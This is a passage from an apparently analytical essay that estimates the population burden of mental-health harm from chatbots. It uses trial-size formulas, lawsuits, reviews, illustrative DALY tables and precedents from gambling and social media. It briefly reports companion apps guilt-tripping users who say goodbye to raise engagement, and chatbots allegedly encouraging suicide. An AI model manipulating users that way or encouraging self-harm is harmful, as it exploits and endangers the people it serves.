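Among ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, that would be 2.7 million people.

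Detecting a small increase in a risk that already exists takes even more participants. For a trial with an 80% chance of finding a real difference, at the usual 5% level of significance, the number needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the risks in the two groups. If a chatbot raised the yearly risk of a psychotic episode among vulnerable people from 20 to 22 in 1,000, the trial would need about 81,000 vulnerable people in each group. It would also have to give half of them a product that the researchers suspected of causing psychosis, which no ethics committee is likely to approve.

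Observational studies can last longer than experiments. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and resurveyed 439 of them about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, and less interaction with other people appeared to account for the link. The researchers adjusted for the 63% who had dropped out, but this works only if the adjustment's assumptions about who leaves are correct. A shrinking social life could also lead someone to keep talking to an AI companion.

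A survey that questioned 3,843 adolescents twice supports that reverse explanation. Diel and colleagues report that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. The two studies measured different things, so both could be right.

Experiments give clearer results for engagement. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded manipulatively when users said goodbye, for example by making them feel guilty. These tactics significantly increased engagement. Longer conversations increase users' exposure to chatbots but are not in themselves an injury.

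Some trials have found benefits. In 2025 researchers at Dartmouth published a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy. According to *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots*, Therabot significantly reduced symptoms of depression compared with a waiting list, and participants reported a bond with it similar to the one people form with a human therapist. People on a waiting list get no treatment, so the trial doesn't show whether Therabot works better than a therapist, a self-help book or ChatGPT. Østergaard said he was "not impressed" by trials of chatbot therapy so far and called for the same rigour as with other treatments.

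Evidence of benefit and evidence of harm also tend to concern different products. Diel and colleagues point out that studies of chatbots as treatment typically involve clinical oversight or special safeguards, whereas most reports of severe harm involve people using general-purpose chatbots on their own. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of earlier reviews, favours a definition of "chatbot" that includes programs that follow a fixed decision tree. An average benefit across such a wide range of programs would be a poor guide to the effect of ChatGPT.

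Even so, counting only the harms can't establish the net effect on health. If ChatGPT persuades one suicidal person to seek help and deepens another's despair, only the second case is likely to appear in a lawsuit or a study of harmful use.

### What courts and coroners can establish about deaths

In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life, according to ABC7 News. In such cases, chat logs can show what the chatbot wrote, and a coroner can establish that the death was a suicide. But neither shows whether the person would have lived without the chatbot, which must be known to count the death as caused by it.

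Moen had found no ruling of liability for a death by late October 2026, so the record is still largely one side's account. OpenAI says that initial filings often omit important circumstances, which is a reasonable caution, though the company has an obvious interest in it. By February 2026, a California court had coordinated a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had said they would file more. Coordination is a procedural step that does not establish whether the allegations are true.

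The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of deaths. Lawsuits can increase even if deaths don't, because lawyers look for clients or earlier cases receive publicity. Lawsuits also miss deaths where relatives never learn about the conversations or don't want to sue.

Verdicts would help, but they answer a different question from the one an epidemiologist asks. In most civil cases, a court decides whether it is more likely than not that the defendant caused the harm. Suppose that using a chatbot heavily multiplies the risk of suicide by 1.5. Then chatbots are responsible for

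(1.5 − 1) / 1.5 = one third

of the suicides among heavy users. With nothing else to go on, a court would find that each death was probably *not* due to the chatbot, and the official count would be zero. Courts do have other evidence, such as transcripts, and may decide a particular case differently. But adding up verdicts could still give a total well above or below the true one.

Some chatbot users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. About 700,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025 had the same rate, about 70,000 of them would die by suicide in a year, or around 1,350 a week. ChatGPT users differ from the world's population in age and income, so the true number could be considerably higher or lower.

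By the same estimate, very few users who show signs of suicidal planning die by suicide that week. Even if all of those 1,350 people had shown such signs, they would be about one in 900 of the 1.2 million users in OpenAI's count. But a chatbot that raised the suicide rate among its users by 1% would cause about 700 extra deaths a year, and neither hospital notes nor lawsuits would reliably reveal them.

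### What 119 articles leave unknown

Diel and colleagues conducted a scoping review, which maps the research in a field rather than pooling results into one estimate. They began with 3,137 articles and kept 119 on harm to mental health from chatbots built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. They conclude that it remains unclear how often the psychiatric, social and cognitive harms discussed in conceptual articles occur and what impact they have on users.

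Much of the uncertainty comes from the articles' methods. Of the 29 articles on chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested how chatbots respond to prepared prompts, such as messages from an imaginary suicidal user. These tests can measure the share of prompts that get a bad answer, but not the share of users who are harmed. Real users may write differently, have months of chat history, or ignore bad advice. Only two of the 29 articles studied patients' own conversations with a chatbot. The only survey among the 29 suggested that harmful content was uncommon for regular users.

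There is more data on emotional dependence, but researchers have not agreed on a definition. Diel and colleagues cite a study in which 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence on a questionnaire, while OpenAI reported heightened attachment in 0.15% of users. Most of the difference probably comes from how each defines a case. Many of the questionnaires in this research adapt scales for smartphone or internet addiction, and nobody has checked them against clinical assessments of people who depend on chatbots.

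Experiments suggest that people who hand a mental task to a chatbot then perform worse on later tasks. This is the strongest evidence of cause and effect, but it concerns a milder harm than psychosis, the results for critical thinking are mixed, and the long-term effects are unknown. Of the seven articles on psychosis, six were conceptual and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated conversations. The lack of proof that chatbots cause psychosis is therefore partly due to a lack of research on the question.

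Diel and colleagues excluded articles about benefits, so their review can't show that chatbots do more harm than good. They included preprints and did not grade the quality of the studies. Agreement between raters on which articles to include was only moderate. They write that they found no randomised trials of harm, although they cite the 981-person trial, which measured loneliness and dependence. They most likely meant trials designed to test for harm, but a reader who saw only that sentence would think the experimental evidence was thinner than it is.

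Hospitals could collect some of the missing data fairly cheaply. Bergson and colleagues recommend that clinicians routinely ask psychiatric patients about their use of AI. If clinicians asked every patient, including those doing well, a hospital could compare relapse rates among users and non-users with similar histories. It could then study chat logs that patients agreed to share, to see whether the conversations changed before or after the symptoms did.

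## A trial burden calculation for chatbots

Searches of PubMed, arXiv and the wider web found no published estimate of the DALYs lost to chatbots, and GBD researchers do not treat chatbot use as a risk factor. They have enough data on only three risk factors for mental disorders: bullying, partner violence and sexual violence against children. *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023* attributes 18.1% of the burden of mental disorders to these three. Most of that burden has no assigned cause, so chatbots' absence from the list is weak evidence about their effects.

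We can still calculate how large the burden would be under stated assumptions. The numbers of cases and the durations in this table are invented, and only the disability weights come from research.

| Harm in one year | Assumed cases | Assumed years per case | Weight | DALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1,000 | 67 | 1 | 67,000 |
| Psychotic episodes | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.778 | 1,945 |
| Mild depression | 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.145 | 72,500 |
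| Total | | | | 141,445 |

The depression line assumes that a billion people use chatbots and that their use adds 0.1 percentage points to the share who have a mild episode during the year. All three lines include only cases that would not have occurred without chatbots.

Among a billion users, 1,000 extra deaths would raise the number of suicides by about 1%. Assuming 67 years of life lost per death is reasonable for people who die in their early twenties but too high for a wider range of ages. On average, about 49 years are lost per suicide, and 13,300 years were lost in the 237 deaths that GBD researchers attribute to anorexia, or 56 per death. At 49 years per death, the first line would fall to 49,000 DALYs.

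The estimated number of psychotic episodes has the least evidence behind it. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzes 185 accounts from people who said a chatbot had harmed their own mental health or that of someone close to them. These people volunteered for an online survey, so their accounts can't be used to calculate a rate. The accounts could help estimate how long episodes last, though, because the researchers recorded when events happened and what healthcare was used.

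The weights of 0.145 and 0.778 come from the 2015 revision. Both are probably current, because GBD 2023 refers readers to earlier publications for its weights and acute psychosis still has the highest weight of any condition. The older 2010 set, reproduced on the website jefftk, gives mild depression a weight of 0.159 and acute schizophrenia 0.756. Those weights would raise the total by only 5%, to about 148,000. But the 2010 uncertainty interval for mild depression, 0.107 to 0.223, would by itself put the third line anywhere between 53,500 and 111,500 DALYs.

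### A slight effect on a billion people

In this example, mild depression causes more health loss than 1,000 deaths, even though only one user in a thousand has an extra episode. One death causes as much health loss as 924 of these episodes, but there are a million extra episodes. A three-month psychotic episode accounts for about 0.19 DALYs, less than three episodes of mild depression, because it is short.

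People who rely on the news would have little reason to consider the third line. The team that collected 71 articles about 36 mental health crises wrote in Stuff that the coverage concentrates on suicide and hospitalisation. If all 36 people had died, each losing 67 years of life, the total would be about 2,400 DALYs. Extra depression in one of every 30,000 users would cause the same loss.

Most trials could not detect the assumed effect on depression. Suppose 3% of people would, without a chatbot, have a mild episode during the year. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3.1% would need about 460,000 people in each group, or 930,000 in all. The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI had 981 participants. Global health statistics wouldn't reveal the effect either. The 72,500 DALYs are about 0.04% of the burden of mental disorders, and the uncertainty interval for that burden is 100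 million DALYs wide.

The example shows only that the total burden could be much larger than the severe cases suggest, even when the list of those cases is short and a few trials have had null results. It doesn't show that the effect is real. A harm too small to detect looks the same as no harm, and anyone can produce a large burden by multiplying an invented effect by a billion.

### Changing each input tenfold

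The next table shows the total when one of the three assumed case counts is ten times smaller or larger and the others stay the same.

| Number that changes | Total if ten times smaller | Total if ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 81,000 | 744,000 |
| Psychotic episodes | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| Extra cases of depression | 76,000 | 794,000 |

Each line is the product of its inputs, so changing the duration of an illness tenfold has the same effect as changing the number of cases tenfold. Some inputs can't change that much. A disability weight can't exceed 1, a person can't lose 670 years of life, and ten billion users would be more than the world's population. An episode of depression could last five years instead of six months, but one lasting 18 days would barely meet the usual definition of the illness.

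Extra depression moves the total most, though only just. If the example had started with 1,100 deaths instead of 1,000, deaths would have come first. The low position of psychosis is more robust, but it depends on the assumption that people recover. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 people went on to have a lasting illness for 20 years, at the 2010 weight of 0.576 for schizophrenia between acute phases. That would add

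1,000 × 20 × 0.576 = 11,520 DALYs,

which would make the line for psychosis seven times as large. It would still be a fifth of the line for deaths. Most of the patients in the Vanderbilt study were in their first episode, so whether they recover is an important gap in the evidence.

A better reason than the table to concentrate on depression is that nobody knows whether chatbots make it worse on average. If they reduced the share of users with mild depression by 0.1 percentage points instead of raising it, the third line would become −72,500 and the total would be about −3,600. The total would then show a slight gain in health, even though it still included the same 1,000 deaths and 10,000 psychotic episodes.

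### What it would take to match bullying or alcohol

One can calculate how many cases of chatbot harm would equal an established burden, rather than guess the number of cases. For bullying, *Global trends and regional differences in the burden of anxiety disorders* gives 2.03 million DALYs from anxiety and 1.71 million from major depression in 2019, or 3.74 million in total. The intervals are wide, and their lower ends add up to 0.94 million.

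Two estimates of the burden from alcohol differ by about a factor of two. Hay and colleagues attribute 2.0% of all DALYs, or about 56 million, to high alcohol use. *National, regional, and global statistics on alcohol consumption* attributes about 116 million DALYs to alcohol in 2019: 11.8 million from infections and from maternal, newborn and nutritional conditions, 60.5 million from other diseases, and 43.6 million from injuries.

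The second figure is twice as high, probably because the two teams count different harms and differ in how strongly they link those harms to drinking. Other things being equal, the second figure should be lower, because it compares actual drinking with everyone abstaining for life, while GBD researchers use the level of exposure at which risk is lowest. The dates don't explain the gap either, because the GBD figure has barely changed since 2010.

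The table shows how many deaths would match each total, counting each death as 67 years. It also shows what share of a billion users would have to experience an extra six-month episode of mild depression to match it.

| Burden to match | DALYs | Deaths alone | Extra depression alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying, lower ends of the intervals | 0.94 million | 14,000 | 1.3% of users |
| Bullying, central estimate | 3.74 million | 56,000 | 5.2% of users |
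| Alcohol, Hay and colleagues | 56 million | 836,000 | 77% of users |
| Alcohol, higher estimate | 116 million | 1.7 million | 160% of users |

Chatbots could not plausibly match alcohol through these harms. About 700,000 people a year die by suicide from all causes, fewer than the 836,000 deaths in the table. Depression could make up the difference only if most users became ill. Matching the higher estimate for alcohol would require the average user to spend more than nine months of the year with depression caused by a chatbot.

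Bullying is a closer comparison. To match the central estimate for bullying, chatbots would have to account for about 8% of the world's suicides or add about 26 million people to the number who have depression at any given time. About 236 million people now have major depression. Either effect would be enormous, though one a quarter as large would match the lower ends of the intervals.

The bullying total leaves out suicide, so comparing it with a chatbot total that includes deaths understates the relative harm of bullying. It is fairer to compare only depression. To match the 1.71 million DALYs from major depression caused by bullying, chatbots would have to cause extra mild depression in 2.4% of users, which is 24 times the effect assumed in the example.

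The estimates for bullying rest on much better evidence. *The contribution of bullying victimisation to the burden of anxiety* found 22 longitudinal studies that linked childhood bullying to later anxiety or depression. It attributed 10.8% of Australia's burden of depressive disorders to bullying, with an interval from 5.7% to 16.1%. There is little comparable research on chatbots beyond a few surveys that questioned the same users twice.

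### Subtracting the benefits

Chatbots could prevent much illness, because so few people get adequate treatment. GBD researchers estimate that 9.1% of people with major depression received minimally adequate treatment in 2021. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* cites several reviews that found promising effects on distress and quality of life, but notes that most of the chatbots in those reviews used predefined responses or static data. The calculation therefore also has to assume the size of the benefit from a chatbot like ChatGPT.

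At the global rate of 2.8%, 28 million of a billion users have major depression. Suppose that chatbots turned a moderate case into a mild one for a year in 1% of them. With the 2010 weights, the gain would be

280,000 × (0.406 − 0.159) ≈ 69,000 DALYs,

which would cut the total from about 141,000 to 72,000. If chatbots also prevented 1,100 suicides, at 67 years each, the net burden would fall just below zero.

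A randomised comparison of people with and without a chatbot measures the net effect on depression, because the average already includes the people the chatbot helped. Subtracting prevented depression from that result would count the benefit twice. Lawsuits and hospital notes give a gross count of harm, so an analyst can subtract prevented deaths from it.

### Whether one user's benefit can cancel another's death

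Adding and subtracting DALYs treats sparing 924 people six months of mild depression as equal to preventing one death. One defence is that health services make such trades whenever they divide a budget between saving lives and relieving illness. The case for subtracting is stronger when both the harms and the benefits are measured in lives. If chatbots cause 1,000 suicides and prevent 1,100, withdrawing them would leave 100 more people dead, and those people matter as much as the victims whose names are known.

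The opposing answer is that the person who dies gets nothing from other people's relief. Some philosophers hold that no number of minor benefits can outweigh a death. Others accept that enough minor benefits can outweigh a death when a health service chooses whom to help, but not when a company's product contributes to the death. The surveys used to set the disability weights don't resolve this disagreement, because none of the health programmes that respondents compared killed anyone.

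Which figure to use depends partly on the decision. A government considering a ban needs the net figure, because a ban would remove the benefits as well as the harms. A company that could stop its chatbot from encouraging suicide while keeping its benefits doesn't need the net figure, because the benefits to other users don't justify leaving the fault in place. Publishing both figures would inform both decisions and prevent a favourable average from obscuring deaths that the company could have avoided.

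### What the calculation can and cannot settle

The calculation is good enough to reject some claims. Chatbots can't now be damaging health as much as alcohol unless they are causing an epidemic of suicide or depression that would be hard to miss, or doing other kinds of harm. The few dozen cases that have made the news don't show that the burden is trivial, because the third line could be thirty times as large as all those cases together.

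This calculation can't rank chatbots among other risks. Dividing or multiplying all three case counts by ten gives totals of 14,000 or 1.4 million DALYs, and subtracting plausible benefits would make the lower total negative. The total also omits harms that lack a disability weight. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from human contact, which can harm people even when a chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe.

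The most useful measurement would be the average effect on depression. For a company with a billion users, the 930,000 participants would be fewer than one user in a thousand. The company could randomly assign each of them one of two versions of its chatbot and ask them all to complete a short questionnaire. This would show which version was better for users, but not whether either was better than no chatbot.

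Studying deaths requires a different method, because even a study of that size would include only about 80 suicides a year at the world's average rate. Chung and colleagues call for formal safety monitoring to find out whether the harms in news reports match patterns of clinical risk. For suicide, that would mean linking death records to chatbot use and comparing people who died with similar people who did not.

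## Psychological harms that are mild, widespread or hard to attribute

The figure for extra mild depression changed the result of the trial calculation the most, but nobody has measured the underlying effect. More research funding would help, but some psychological harms would still be hard to count because they are slight, develop slowly, or are hard to separate from the troubles that led people to use a chatbot. Researchers who study gambling and social media have faced the same difficulties for years and still disagree about what they found.

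### Where counting breaks down

A burden estimate starts with a diagnosis, and some of what chatbot users experience has none. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who report a "spiritual awakening" or similar experience after long conversations. These experiences can be profound and destabilising, but psychiatrists don't recognise them as mental illness, so someone who gave up a job because of one would add nothing to the estimated years lived with disability.

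Other users have familiar symptoms, such as low mood or poor sleep, but too few for a diagnosis. The accounts also give these symptoms a weight of zero. Suppose that each of a billion users lost one ten-thousandth of a healthy year, or about 53 minutes, because of chatbots. The total would be 100,000 DALYs, more than the 72,500 in the depression line. This total is hard to interpret, because hardly anyone would notice losing 53 minutes in a year, yet DALYs are meant to add up losses across people.

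Harm can also build up so slowly that no single message looks dangerous. Safety tests that use more than one message tend to stop after five turns, whereas harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. In one longer test of 40-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI found that the August 2025 version of its GPT-5 model gave fewer desirable answers as the conversation went on, while the October version held steadier. But even a complete transcript is an unreliable guide to a person's state of mind. A calm person and a person in crisis can write much the same words, and psychiatrists' highest-risk patients are sometimes those who say the least.

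Asking users directly may not reveal these harms, because users may not know about them. In May 2026 Elon University surveyed 1,505 American adults, of whom 1,163 used chatbots or similar tools. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 39% of these users felt they were growing overly dependent on the tools for answers instead of thinking for themselves. It also reports that 51% said they were lazy or took easy shortcuts at least some of the time, and 22% had felt manipulated. Yet 42% said that AI had improved their critical thinking, and only 8% said AI had made it worse.

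At least 31% of users (39% minus 8%) must therefore feel overly dependent without reporting any damage to their critical thinking. Some of them may still reason as well as before. Others may have lost an ability without noticing, since people who always use a tool rarely find out how they would manage without it. The survey can't separate the two groups because it asked for opinions and didn't test anyone. Respondents were more pessimistic about other people, with 55% of all adults not confident that others would keep the ability to think critically.

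People who notice a problem sometimes write about it online. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, used language models to sort posts from two Reddit forums, r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction. Difficulty with self-control was the most common experience, at about 39% of classified posts, and 153 posts dealt with relapse, recovery and support. The percentages imply that the researchers classified only about 1,185 of the 2,428 posts they collected. People who join a forum about chatbot addiction have also already decided that they have a problem, so their posts are useful for writing survey questions but can't show how common these problems are among users.

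### Unhappy people who turn to chatbots

A survey can find a strong link between chatbot use and depression even if chatbots have no effect on depression. Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 have depression for unrelated reasons. Half of them talk to a chatbot a lot, because they are lonely or can't sleep, compared with a fifth of the other 900. There are then 50 + 180 = 230 heavy users, of whom 22% have depression, and 770 other people, of whom 6.5% do. Heavy users appear to have 3.3 times the risk. Using that figure, the formula for the population attributable fraction would attribute 35% of the group's depression to chatbots, although they caused none of it.

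Browne, Tulloch and colleagues (2025), in *Economic and Social Costing of Gambling in Aotearoa New Zealand 2023-24*, point out that gambling may lead to depression and that people with depression may gamble to escape it. Researchers call the second possibility reverse causation. It is harder to remove when the first effect is also real, because comparing gamblers with non-gamblers mixes up the two. Comparing people who use companion apps with people who don't would have the same problem, since the apps may make people lonelier and lonely people may turn to the apps.

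Adjusting for earlier mental health helps only if researchers measured it before people started using a chatbot. If they ask about depression afterwards and compare only people who gave the same answer, they remove from the comparison any depression that chatbots caused, which is the harm the study was meant to find.

The comparison group of people who don't use chatbots is also shrinking. Rainie and Anderson found that 65% of American adults had used a chatbot or similar tool in the past week, and those who hadn't are unlikely to resemble those who had. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that if everybody smoked 20 cigarettes a day, smoking would be equally common among people with and without lung cancer, and researchers comparing them would conclude that the disease was genetic. A cause that affects everyone can't explain why one person falls ill and another doesn't,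 however many cases it produces.

### How large a trial would have to be

Random assignment solves the problem of reverse causation but needs enormous numbers when the effect is small. Suppose that 5.0% of people without a chatbot would have depression at the end of a trial, and that a chatbot raises this to 5.1%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of people needed in each group is

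7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.051 × 0.949) / 0.001² ≈ 752,000,

or about 1.5 million in total. The required number depends on the square of the difference, so an effect half as large needs four times as many people.

This assumes that everyone follows the researchers' instructions. If half of the comparison group used a chatbot anyway, the group's rate of depression would rise to 5.05%. The difference would shrink to 0.05 percentage points, and the trial would need about 3 million people in each group.

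A large sample alone wouldn't make the result trustworthy. If one in fifty of the participants who became depressed in the chatbot group didn't complete the final questionnaire, the measured rate in that group would fall from 5.1% to 5.0% and the measured effect would disappear. Most studies lose more people than that, and the year-long survey of Character.AI users lost 63% of its participants.

Comparing average symptom scores requires fewer people than counting diagnoses. If scores follow a normal curve and a chatbot worsens everyone's symptoms slightly, a rise from 5.0% to 5.1% above the diagnostic cutoff corresponds to a shift of about 0.01 standard deviations in the average. (A standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically vary.) Detecting this shift takes about 170,000 people in each group, less than a quarter as many as counting diagnoses would require, because every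 score provides information, not just those near the cutoff. The average also reflects worsening in people who stay below the cutoff. But a severe effect on a few people may barely change the average, especially if others benefit.

### Many people at low risk

Rose also used Down's syndrome to show why mild harm could matter more in total than severe harm. The risk of having a baby with the condition was 0.7 in 1,000 for mothers under 30 and 13 in 1,000 for mothers aged 40 to 44. But mothers under 30 had 78% of all babies. They had 51% of the babies with the condition, compared with 13% for mothers aged 40 and over.

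Rose drew from such cases what he called the prevention paradox, that a measure can do a lot of good for a population while offering very little to each person who takes part. Making a chatbot a little less flattering to everybody might prevent more harm than a special programme for users in crisis. But nearly every user would have been fine anyway, and many might miss the flattery. Rose also warned that a small risk easily outweighs a small benefit per person. In one large trial, a cholesterol-lowering drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, although fatal complications affected only about one patient in 1,000 a year.

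Whether most of the harm falls on low-risk people depends on the size of each group and the difference in risk between them. If 900 million light users of chatbots each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, and 10 million heavy users each had a 1 in 200 chance, the light users would account for 90,000 cases and the heavy users for 50,000. If the heavy users' risk were 1 in 50 instead, they would account for 200,000 cases, and a programme aimed at them would have more cases to prevent. Nobody yet knows how steeply the risk from chatbots rises with use.

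### What happened when researchers weighed gambling

Gambling is the closest precedent for trying to quantify this kind of harm. Surveys often use the Problem Gambling Severity Index, which has nine questions, each scored from 0 to 3. A total of 1 or 2 counts as low risk, 3 to 7 as moderate risk, and 8 or more as problem gambling. Someone who sometimes feels guilty about gambling but answers "never" to every other question scores 1 and is classed as a low-risk gambler.

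Browne, Langham and colleagues (2016) estimated the health lost to gambling in the Australian state of Victoria. They asked gamblers which of 72 harms, from reduced savings to bankruptcy, they had experienced. They then described typical combinations of these harms to experts, gamblers and members of the public, and asked how much each combination would reduce a person's quality of life. One method was the time trade-off. If a respondent considers ten years with the harms as good as 8.7 years without them, the harms have a weight of 1 − 8.7/10 = 0.13.

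*A population-level metric for gambling-related harm* (Browne, Greer and colleagues, 2017) gave problem gambling an average harm weight of 0.44, moderate-risk gambling 0.29 and low-risk gambling a lower weight still. The total harm came to 101,675 years of healthy life lost, about two-thirds of the figure for either alcohol dependence or major depression. Low-risk gamblers accounted for half of the total because there were so many of them, and problem gamblers for only 15%.

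One reason to doubt the 0.13 weight is that it is close to the 0.145 that burden-of-disease researchers use for mild depression. The methods differ, so the two weights aren't strictly comparable, but it would be surprising if people who sometimes feel guilty about a bet were nearly as badly off as people with mild depression.

Delfabbro and King (2017), in *Prevention paradox logic and problem gambling*, argued that such studies had set the threshold for harm too low and confused behaviour with its consequences. Yes-or-no questions also understate harms that problem gamblers experience repeatedly. Delfabbro, King and Georgiou (2020), in *Opportunity Cost and Gambling*, looked at the ten harms that low-risk gamblers reported most often. Six, including reduced savings and less time with other people, seemed to be little more than the result of choosing one activity over another. Someone who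 goes to a football match every week also has less money and time for other things.

The critics proposed separating such *substitution* from two more serious kinds of item. One covers putting gambling ahead of something essential, such as paying a bill. The other covers harm to an important part of life, such as losing sleep from worry about gambling. In the original data, 21% of low-risk gamblers reported reduced savings, but only 1.9% reported paying bills late and 1.3% reported losing sleep from worry.

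Browne and Rockloff (2017), in *The dangers of conflating gambling-related harm with disordered gambling*, replied that their team had never counted a dip in savings as a fixed amount of harm. Respondents had judged each combination as a whole and could say that it did no damage. They argued that harm was a matter of degree and that researchers should not decide in advance which harms were trivial. They also said their estimate did not rely on the prevention paradox, which concerns the number of cases of a specific outcome, not the total loss of quality of life. They conceded that stigma and the framing of the questions might have inflated the weights for mild cases, but thought the bias would have to be very large to change their main conclusion. They agreed that somebody needed to account for the benefits of gambling.

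Browne's own team provided part of the answer in *Benchmarking gambling screens to health-state utility* (Browne, Russell and colleagues, 2022). They gave 2,603 Australian gamblers a general health questionnaire instead of asking people to imagine the effects of gambling, as they had before. They then compared those with and without gambling problems, adjusting for differences such as age, income, drinking and mental illness. The table shows how the results changed.

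| Group | Weight from descriptions | Share of total harm | Weight from health questionnaire | Share of total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.13 | 50.2% | 0.005 | 14.6% |
| Moderate risk | 0.29 | 34.5% | 0.050 | 52.6% |
| Problem gambling | 0.44 | 15.2% | 0.099 | 32.8% |

The total for Victoria fell to about 19,700 DALYs a year, a fifth of the earlier figure. Even this is probably too high, because the researchers multiplied percentages of gamblers by what they describe as the whole adult population. That mistake would not affect the shares.

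The weight for low-risk gamblers was not statistically significant. Its margin of error runs from a loss of about 0.017 to a gain of about 0.007. Across all the low-risk gamblers in the calculation, that range is from a loss of nearly 10,000 DALYs to a gain of nearly 4,000. The study of 2,603 people measured the harm to problem gamblers fairly well, but it could not establish whether low-risk gamblers, the largest group, were worse or better off.

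The lower weights only partly support the critics. The health questionnaire covers pain and physical functioning, which gambling rarely affects, so it may miss real distress. Adjusting for depression and anxiety may also have removed some harm that gambling caused. Browne and colleagues caution that the sizes of the old and new weights are not directly comparable. They also grouped gamblers by how many harms each reported from a list of ten. Even the mildest of these groups had significantly worse health, with a weight of 0.020, and accounted for 42% of the total.

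Other studies have continued to find a large share of harm among people with few problems. *The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement* (Browne, Rawat and colleagues, 2021), a review by the same team, cites a comparison of wellbeing scores that attributes 46% of the harm to low-risk gamblers. It also describes survey data in which people who reported even one of the disputed harms, such as reduced savings, had lower wellbeing and more distress. This is evidence that the answers reflect real harm, but people who are already struggling may be quicker to notice a fall in their savings.

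The claim that problem gamblers suffer only a minority of the harm has held up well in the Victorian data, where their share is about a third or less on every measure. Whether low-risk gamblers suffer half of it depends on the method. Researchers studying chatbots would have to make the same choices about what counts as harm. They would find harm almost everywhere if they counted an evening spent with a chatbot instead of the television, but if they counted only psychosis and suicide attempts, they would miss the user who keeps putting off seeing friends. Sorting answers into the critics' three groups and publishing a total for each would at least let readers see how much the results depend on the definition.

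### How one small effect became two conclusions

The dispute over social media concerns effects that both sides might describe as small. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, Orben and Przybylski analysed three large datasets and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' wellbeing. They concluded that the effects were too small to warrant a change in policy. In its announcement, *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing*, the Oxford Internet Institute said that regularly eating potatoes had nearly as strong a negative association with wellbeing, and wearing glasses a stronger one.

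Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough to cause …*, reach the opposite conclusion. They ask whether social media is a reasonably safe product for children and answer that it isn't. They draw on surveys of young people and studies like Orben and Przybylski's, but also on companies' internal documents, experiments in which people cut down their use, and reports from parents, teachers and clinicians.

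Some of the disagreement is about how to express a small association. If technology use explains 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, the correlation between them is √0.004 ≈ 0.06. An adolescent who uses technology one standard deviation more than average would then have wellbeing about 0.06 standard deviations lower. This difference is small for one person, but if the link were causal and every adolescent's wellbeing fell by this amount, many more would be struggling. On a normal curve, the share below a cutoff that used to mark the lowest 5% would rise to 5.7%, or nearly 7,000 more adolescents in every million.

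According to WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report*, the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on wellbeing, accepts that many scholars would consider an effect of 0.09 standard deviations relatively trivial. But the institute argues that such an effect could add up to substantial harm among millions or billions of young people. In the same calculation, a fall of 0.09 standard deviations would increase the share below the cutoff by one fifth, from 5% to 6%.

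Neither way of describing the difference shows that social media caused it. If unhappy adolescents go online more, the correlation overstates the true effect. It could also understate it. The share of variation explained depends on how much people's use varies, so, as with Rose's smokers, it is a poor guide to the effect of a change that reaches a whole generation at once. The comparison with potatoes is a fair warning about correlations in large datasets, but a government can't use it to estimate how many adolescents would feel better if they used social media less.

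A small effect can be real without being the best one to work on. Commbox's *World Happiness Report 2026*, a summary of the 2026 report, compares social media use with pupils' sense of belonging at school. Among girls in the UK and Ireland, the gain in life satisfaction associated with moving from low to high belonging is four times the gain associated with moving from high to low social media use. Across 47 countries, it is six times as large. A school that can fund only one programme should consider these ratios, provided it knows how to make pupils feel they belong.

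### Losses that are not ill health

A larger trial wouldn't detect losses that health questionnaires don't cover. Loss of skill is the easiest of these to measure, because researchers can test how well people do a task without AI. Such tests don't show how much the loss matters, which depends on whether anyone will need the skill again.

The gambling critics' distinction between substitution and harm applies almost unchanged to relationships. A widower who talks to a chatbot on evenings he would otherwise have spent alone has given up nothing. If he stops answering his daughter's calls, an important part of his life has got worse, even if he feels content. His daughter has lost something too, and a study of users would not measure her loss. Browne and colleagues estimated in 2016 that 13.8% of gambling harm fell on people other than the gambler.

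Loss of autonomy is even harder to assess. In the Elon survey, 73% of users said they follow AI recommendations at least sometimes, and 43% use AI for major decisions. But taking advice doesn't make a person less autonomous, and two-thirds of users said they check answers against other sources. Users lose autonomy if they can no longer weigh the advice for themselves, or if they act on it in ways they would reject on reflection. Some people, for example, sent romantic messages that Claude had written and later felt that the words weren't their own. Someone who hands every difficult choice to a chatbot may well sleep better as a result, which a health measure would record as an improvement.

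### Wellbeing-years and capabilities

One alternative to the DALY is the wellbeing-year (WELLBY), a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. People answer a single question about how satisfied they are with their lives. Their answers can reflect loneliness, a lapsed friendship or mild unhappiness without requiring a diagnosis. They can also reflect the pleasure and help that people get from chatbots.

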